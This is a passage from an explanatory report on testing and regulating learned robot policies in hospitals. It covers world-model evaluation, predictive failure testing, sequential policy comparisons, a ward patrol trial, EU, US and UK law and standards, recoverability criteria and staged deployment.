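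A policy's success rate is harder to estimate under shifted conditions. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested fixed policies with a bowl in familiar and unfamiliar places. An ordinary world model misjudged their success rates by 12 percentage points in the familiar places and 28 in the unfamiliar ones. Extra training to match the physics more closely reduced the error to 6 points in both cases. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so they could be larger against a real robot.

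*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its world model tended to underrate policies for familiar actions and overrate them for unfamiliar ones. Altered inputs often make a policy act in unfamiliar ways, so such a model may overrate the policy in the cases a hospital wants to test.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) contains the largest comparison with real robots. The team adapted the video generator Veo to a two-armed robot with four cameras and checked its predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. To create altered conditions, they edited the first image, for example by adding a coloured cloth or a large soft toy, and had the model generate the rest of the video.

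For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. But the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so they cannot be used to work out how often the policy would really fail. The tests did not include changes in lighting. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, so the results do not cover a one-minute delivery. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

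The world model's most convincing use was finding dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on the keyboard. The Gemini Robotics Team set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. For this purpose, a world model only has to identify possible dangers, because a real test can then confirm or reject each one.

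### Predicting failures from edited images

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted failures without simulating any movement. They used an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the colour of the light, in images recorded at the start of a run. A vision-language model rejected edits that did not follow the instruction. The policy's own encoder then turned each edited image into features, and the software measured their distance from the features of the training images.

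The prediction is simply

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged as unfamiliar

The predicted success rate is the percentage of images that the threshold does not flag. The team set the threshold so that this prediction was correct under normal conditions. Their two imitation policies for grasping objects succeeded in about 65% of normal runs, so the threshold flagged about 35% of normal images. If it flags 80% of the images with blue light, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%.

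More than 500 real runs tested the predicted success rates under 12 changes, including coloured light, objects that partly hid others, and a person near the table. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each real success rate came from about 20 runs, so even perfect predictions would have shown an average error of up to about 9 points. The predictions for the first policy were therefore about as good as the test could detect.

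The method also correctly predicted a surprising result. Changing the table's height cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made hardly any difference. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most. After retraining, the policy's success under those changes rose two- to sevenfold.

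The method could help engineers decide which real tests to do first on a ward, but it has limits. The edits changed the colour of the light but left the shadows unchanged. The software examined only the first image of each run, so it would miss a problem that develops halfway down the corridor. It also can't predict failures caused by a late record or a laser beam that passes through glass, because neither changes the camera image. In tests of runtime monitors, policies also often succeeded on unfamiliar images.

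### Comparing two policies

Hospitals and developers often need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often evaluate robot arms with only 10 to 60 trials and do not report whether the difference between policies is statistically valid. A conventional test needs about 430 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one.

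If evaluators check the results after every few runs and stop as soon as the new policy is significantly ahead, ten checks with an ordinary test at the 5% level raise the chance of a false discovery to about 19%. Sequential tests account for repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for success rates, called STEP, which needs fewer runs when the difference between the policies is large.

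Snyder and colleagues extended the idea to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that the robot completed. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the software calculates

new X = X · (1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses from the earlier results. The test declares the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, the chance that X ever gets that high is at most one in 20.

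With ξ = 0.5, X grows by a factor of 1.5 when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves in the reverse case. Eight wins in a row for the new policy are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If both policies fail, X stays the same. With partial scores, however, X still rises if the new policy completes 80% of the task and the old one completes 30%.

Running each policy 50 times on each of five real robot-arm tasks would have taken 500 runs. STEP needed 376, and the new test with partial scores needed 286. On the litter-clearing task, 50 runs per policy were not enough to reach a decision from successes alone, but 36 were enough with partial scores.

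These guarantees require runs that are independent and take place under the same mix of conditions. If the old policy runs by day and the new one by night, the results will mainly reflect the difference in lighting. Engineers should therefore mix runs of the two policies in random order. They also need to define partial scores carefully, because a robot that completes 90% of a delivery and then hits someone should not score 0.9.

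### Trials on the ward

The patrol robot on the Spanish orthopaedic ward used conventional navigation, but its development shows how much testing on site can add. Gebellí and Ros first drove a prototype around the ward by remote control for a week, four hours a day, at different times between nine in the morning and midnight. On a later visit they tested four kinds of sensor there: a colour and depth camera, a thermal camera, radio tags and Bluetooth beacons. The thermal camera was important at night and also helped in front of bright windows. The final robot also used Bluetooth signals from the nurses' phones to estimate whether a nurse was nearby.

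The team returned again to map the ward and improve navigation around its obstacles. Just before the trial, they spent four days on site adjusting the alarm thresholds, speeds and safety margins, and checking that the devices could communicate everywhere on the ward. Some faults appeared only during long patrols. For example, the camera sometimes stopped delivering images at the right rate, which had never happened in shorter laboratory tests. The team added a recovery mode that paused the patrol and restarted the camera.

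During the trial, the robot covered 78.2 km in 641 patrols. Staff pressed the emergency button 45 times, or about once every 1.7 km, and restarted the whole system 36 times, or about once every nine hours. These counts are a useful baseline for a learned policy on the same ward. If the policy needed 24 restarts in the same number of hours, the improvement could still be due to chance. A drop in navigation alarms from 225 to 150 would be convincing, provided the alarms were independent. The published table of events does not include collisions or near misses.

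The trial could not measure how well the robot detected falls, because the robot was never present at a real one. One member of staff lay down on the floor to test it, and it did not react. A series of staged falls, in different rooms and at different times of day, would have given a detection rate within a few days.

The trial's records also had errors. Staff classified 40 of the 68 closed-door alarms as false, but staff on some shifts had confused the two answers, so the figure is unreliable. The team was also still modifying the software in the first weeks, and patients and staff from a palliative unit began to move in during the third week. To measure a failure rate, engineers would have to leave the software unchanged and note every change on the ward.

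Failures on site are most useful if engineers can replay them on each new version of the policy. Gebellí and Ros never stored camera images, to protect patients' privacy, so nobody could later examine the images that preceded a false alarm. A hospital that wants to learn from such failures has to agree beforehand with patients and staff on what the robot may record, who may see it and when it must be deleted.

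## Standards, approval and staged introduction in hospitals

How much testing the law requires depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the robot to do. A robot that carries medicines to a ward is machinery, like a warehouse vehicle. A robot that lifts patients or helps them relearn to walk is normally a medical device, because it treats or compensates for an illness, injury or disability. Software that reads records is a medical device if it guides the treatment of individual patients, but usually not if it only schedules transport.

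These are the main laws in December 2026:

| | Delivery robot | Robot that lifts or treats patients | Software that guides treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC, replaced on 20 January 2027 | Medical Device Regulation 2017/745 | Medical Device Regulation 2017/745 |
| US | Workplace safety law; no federal approval before sale | Device law, enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Device law, with an exemption for some advice to clinicians |
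| Great Britain | Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 |

### Delivery robots in the EU

TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes 20 January 2027 as a cut-off date with no overlap, so the old directive governs every machine a manufacturer places on the market up to and including 19 January. Two robots of the same model can therefore come under different laws if one is supplied in December 2026 and the other in February 2027.

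The new regulation adds requirements for machines that drive themselves. According to CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, such a machine must use physical borders or obstacle detection to travel safely in its working area. It may also have a human supervisor, who receives its alerts and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so a delivery robot there depends on obstacle detection, and its lasers are less reliable near glass.

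Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define this behaviour. The term might cover only software that keeps learning after sale, or it might also cover networks that are trained beforehand and then frozen, as most learned policies are.

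Suppose a frozen policy steers the robot and a conventional safety scanner triggers the protective stop. An outside body has to examine the policy only if the term covers frozen networks as well as continued learning, and the policy performs a safety function. A manufacturer can avoid the question by leaving every safety function to the scanner. That is often sound engineering, except near glass, where the policy and the scanner can fail at the same time.

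The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add few duties for such robots before 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of stand-alone uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also stopped most of the Act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, explains that manufacturers will then, in principle, need no separate assessment under the AI Act.

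Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It does not set a minimum success rate in dim light or a limit on how old a room assignment may be.

Many delivery robots may never have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. AI built into a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs outside assessment. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble adds that software used only for automation or convenience has no safety function. A steering policy probably still counts as a safety component, because its failure can send a heavy robot into a patient. Whether the robot needs outside assessment would then depend on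 how the undefined term "self-evolving" is interpreted.

### Medical robots and record software

Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, so from 2 August 2028 a lifting robot may have to satisfy both that Act and device law. The Act's high-risk duties again apply only if the device needs outside assessment. Ordinary powered patient hoists are usually in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers assess their own devices. If a lifting robot with a learned policy were placed in that class, the high-risk duties would not apply to it, even though it could drop someone. It is uncertain whether authorities would accept that classification.

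In the US, RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. This total is a poor measure of the agency's experience with learned movement, because a surgeon directly controls the best-known of these systems. HospiMedica's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Regulating Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the agency invited comments on medical devices that use generative AI by publishing a discussion paper, which does not impose requirements.

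Delivery robots need no federal approval in the US. The law requires employers to protect staff from recognised hazards, but it does not cover patients. A hospital that wants proof that a robot drives safely under night lighting therefore has to write the tests into the purchase contract.

Great Britain's machinery rules derive from the old EU directive. The new EU regulation is on the list of EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, according to a memorandum from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026). The coming AI requirements for machinery could therefore apply to a robot in Belfast but not to an identical one in Liverpool.

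For software that works from records, much depends on whether it advises or acts. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis for the advice themselves. A program that changed a drug dose on its own would not qualify. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a finer scale:

| Level | What the software does |
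|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must approve in each case |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without approval of each case |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts as it goes |

The level applies to one task in one workflow, so the same program could be at A1 for doses and A3 for deliveries. Liu and Liu also want hospitals to reduce or suspend the software's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. For example, if the link to the record system had been down for an hour, a dispatcher could drop from A3 to A2, with a nurse confirming each destination. The scale classifies authority, and Liu and Liu do not present their examples as evidence that acting without approval is safe.

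### What the technical standards cover

Technical standards turn general legal duties into more specific requirements. They are mostly voluntary, but in the EU a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

ISO 13482 is the safety standard for robots outside factories. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. By June 2026, a second edition covering service robots in general was a final draft, which ISO listed as in the approval phase. The new scope excludes medical uses, so it would apply to a delivery robot but not to one that treats patients. The 2014 edition requires designers to reduce the risks from wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors, but designers must decide from their own risk assessment which lighting or obstacles to test.

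IEC 60601-1, the basic standard for medical electrical equipment, requires a device to stay safe in normal use and after any single fault. A lifting robot must therefore remain safe if a camera cable breaks. Dim light can spoil the camera's images even when every part works as specified, so a list of component faults can miss the problem. The manufacturer has to find it through the broader risk management that the standard also requires. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera, but it applies only to road vehicles.

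IEC 61496-3, the standard for protective laser scanners, comes closest to testing changed inputs. It includes tests with very dark objects, interfering light and dirt on the scanner's window. These tests show whether the scanner's protective function will detect a black trolley, but not whether the learned policy will steer around it. They also don't establish that a scanner can detect glass.

ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety-related controls. Its performance level d, a common choice for detecting people from driverless vehicles, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million operating hours. Ten robots that each run 12 hours a day operate for a total of 43,800 hours a year, so the fleet would average fewer than one such failure in about 23 years. The laser can fail to detect a glass door on the daily route on every trip, and this calculation would not count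 that as a hardware failure.

None of these five standards sets a pass mark for a learned policy in dim light, with a person behind a curtain or after a late room change. ISO 25874, which is meant to set common safety requirements for service and industrial robots, was still a working draft in April 2026. In describing the draft's scope, ISO assumes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. That fits a ward better than the warehouse assumption that people recognise a moving vehicle and stand still.

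### Permission that depends on recovery

Liu and Liu (2026) turned to physical robots on 26 November in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*. They argue that good performance is necessary before a robot may act on patients, but not enough. Its permitted actions should also depend on what happens when it fails. They set four criteria:

- Someone or something can detect the failure.
- Someone or something can interrupt the action.
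- Staff can reverse the result or treat its effects.
- The possible harm has a limit.

Few hospitals will wait for the tens of thousands of trips needed to show that a robot seldom fails. Hospitals can stage failures to find out much sooner whether staff can recover from them.

The article's example is a robot that repositions a patient in bed. If the robot does not meet the recovery criteria, the hospital has to restrict what it may do, have it redesigned or refuse permission. Applied to the kinds of input error that occur on wards, the criteria might give these answers:

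| Failure | Detectable in time? | Interruptible? | Reversible or treatable? | Harm limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine goes to the wrong bed after a late room change | Only with a wristband scan | Yes, while the drawer is locked | Yes, until the patient takes it | Depends on the medicine |
| Delivery robot drives into a glass door | Yes, with a bumper | Yes | Usually | Yes, at low speed |
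| Repositioning robot presses on an arm hidden by a blanket | Yes, if it measures force | Yes, if it can also back off | Usually | Yes, with a force limit |
| Repositioning robot turns a patient whose spinal injury is not yet on record | No | Too late once the turn begins | Perhaps not | No |

The spinal injury justifies refusing permission for the robot to turn patients unless a nurse confirms, just before each turn, that the patient may be moved. Because the drawer is locked, a wrong delivery can be corrected without changing the robot's learned policy.

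Interrupting a robot is harder during patient handling than the criteria suggest, because a robot that stops halfway through turning a patient may leave them at the edge of the mattress. Designers would have to test stopping at every point of the movement. Detection also depends on monitors, which did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and Liu recognise that a person has control only where intervention can still change the outcome. For instance, a supervisor watching a screen in another room can't catch a patient who is sliding out of bed.

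*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* extends the idea to software that makes a long series of decisions. Each decision may be defensible, but together they can leave fewer and fewer ways to correct a mistake. For example, a dispatcher might postpone three deliveries for good reasons and then have no robot free for an urgent one. The paper proposes reducing the software's authority before the acceptable corrections run out.

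### Six gates for healthcare robots

The *npj Health Systems* article *Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots* proposes six safety gates across the lifecycle of robots that run on large pretrained models, including VLAs. According to Nandi's (2026) summary, *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, the framework requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. It also recommends that testers try to mislead the model with text, images and sound, and that filters cover every type of input.

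Authentication mainly adds protection against attackers to the recovery criteria. A forged delivery order can have the right format, a recent time stamp and a real patient's name, so checks for age and plausibility will accept it. Authentication can reject it because the sender lacks the right key. It can't catch a nurse's typing error, because that order arrives with valid credentials.

Conventional robots are vulnerable to attack too. In April 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on flaws in the server that controls TUG delivery robots. The flaws could have let an attacker on the network take control of the robots without a password. The manufacturer released fixes.

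Neither framework comes with data showing fewer injuries. Liu and Liu call theirs conceptual and in need of empirical validation, and the six-gate article is a perspective piece. A fair test could compare harm per 1,000 trips after introducing the same robot on similar wards with and without the additional controls. Serious injuries should be rare, so the test would have to rely mainly on near misses and staff interventions.

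### From an empty corridor to a working ward

Hospitals can limit the harm from unknown weaknesses by giving a new robot more freedom in steps. For the delivery robot, a plan might look like this:

| Stage | Conditions | What keeps the robot at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | No patients, dummy load, at most 0.5 m/s | Any contact with a wall, glass or test dummy |
| Escorted by day | Real traffic; escort has a stop button; no medicines | Any intervention to prevent a collision |
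| Escorted at night | Normal night lighting, at most 0.5 m/s | More interventions than by day |
| Alone on one route | Linen or empty boxes; staff on call | Blocked beds, or alarms that staff cannot handle in time |
| Wider service | Medicines in a locked drawer; higher speed where the view is clear | Any delivery to the wrong patient |

Night runs come after escorted day runs because corridors, though emptier at night, are not necessarily safer. The lights are dimmer, fewer staff can help, and a patient who is up may be confused or unsteady.

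Slowing the robot from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s makes collisions less severe and easier to avoid, but it also doubles its time in the corridor, so more people will encounter it. Hospitals should therefore count near misses per trip as well as per hour.

Escorting a robot on 100 five-minute trips a day takes more than eight hours of staff time. After ten days, or 1,000 trips, without an intervention, the hospital could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three trips in 1,000 need one. People may also step aside for the nurse walking beside the robot, which makes the robot look better than it is. An escort who stays several metres behind reduces this effect but needs a wireless stop button.

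Several groups recommend starting away from direct patient care. Georgadarellis (2026), drawing on observations of nurses at work, finds robots currently best suited to auxiliary and background roles. Humanoid Guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles* describes a proposal by Kernbach, Brat, Topol and colleagues to start humanoid robots on stocking supplies, moving equipment and helping with cleaning. The robots would take on selected nursing tasks only after validation, and the plan excludes high-risk surgical work. UCLH (2024) announced an international consensus framework for introducing increasingly autonomous surgical robots. The framework considers the views of patients and hospitals as well as developers.

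EU law now allows more supervised trials. Regulation 2026/1744 extends the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards. For machinery, each member state may decide whether to allow such testing, but must adopt a framework for it first. Other laws on testing still apply, so a trial in which an unapproved medical robot lifts patients may also count as a clinical investigation, which requires its own approval and consent.

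### Reporting incidents

EU law requires a device manufacturer to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected and serious decline in health. In the US, hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days about a death that a device may have caused. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer.

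If a delivery robot knocks over a patient in a US hospital, federal rules on devices and workplace injuries may not require a report, because the robot is not a medical device and the patient is not an employee. State rules on harm in hospitals may still apply. A hospital can close this reporting gap by requiring the supplier to record all collisions, near misses and wrong deliveries and share the records.

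Investigators need enough data to reconstruct the robot's inputs. After a collision, they need the policy version, the last minute of sensor data, the commands and any alarms. After a wrong delivery, they also need the task list as the robot received it and the times when the patient moved and when staff entered the move. Without both times, they can't tell a late entry from a software error. Liu and Liu likewise call for forensic records in proportion to the risk.

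### Testing again after a change

A new policy version can fail where the old one worked, even if its average success rate is higher. According to ABB, an industrial robot maker, a "substantial modification" makes a machine legally new under EU machinery law, so it needs a new conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation limits this term to changes that the manufacturer did not plan for and that create or increase a risk. A hospital that makes such a change by retraining a policy on its own recordings may take on the manufacturer's duties.

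The FDA lets medical-device manufacturers agree updates with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. Metavert's *AI Safety in Healthcare* describes the agency's August 2025 guidance on these plans as a formal mechanism for repeated model updates. A plan for a lifting robot could allow retraining on images from darker rooms if the new version makes dangerous movements no more often than the old one, by day or by night. Teaching the robot to lift children would need a new review unless the plan covered it.

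The AI Act's transition rule gives manufacturers a reason to delay design changes. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the Act's duties begin may keep selling that model without meeting them, until it changes the design significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a lifting robot in 2029 that has never had to meet the Act's robustness requirement, and the manufacturer might put off a redesign that would make the robot safer at night. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

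The ward can also change while the software stays the same. The manufacturer won't know that an electrician has fitted new lamps, so the hospital needs a rule that such work triggers a check:

| Change | What to repeat before normal service |
|---|---|
| New policy version | Simulated and real fault tests, then escorted runs by day and night |
| New lamps or blinds | Camera tests at working speed, in each lighting setting |
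| New glass partition | Map check, then slow runs from both directions |
| Repaired camera or laser mount | Calibration, then a short escorted run |
| New record system or room numbers | Deliveries of empty boxes to every room, including late bed changes |
| Different patient group | Review of speed limits and waiting places, then escorted runs |

A hospital with several robots can install a new policy on one of them first and keep the old version available. Switching back to the old version is safe only if it still matches the ward. For example, if the rooms were renumbered when the new policy was installed, a robot running the old one may deliver medicines to the wrong rooms.

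Hospitals need staff on site who can do these checks. In Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots* (2026), Beth Ripley of the US Department of Veterans Affairs names repair capacity and repeatable performance as barriers to wider use. If a camera is knocked out of alignment and no one at a small hospital can recalibrate it, the hospital has to take the robot out of service until a technician arrives or let it drive with the camera misaligned.
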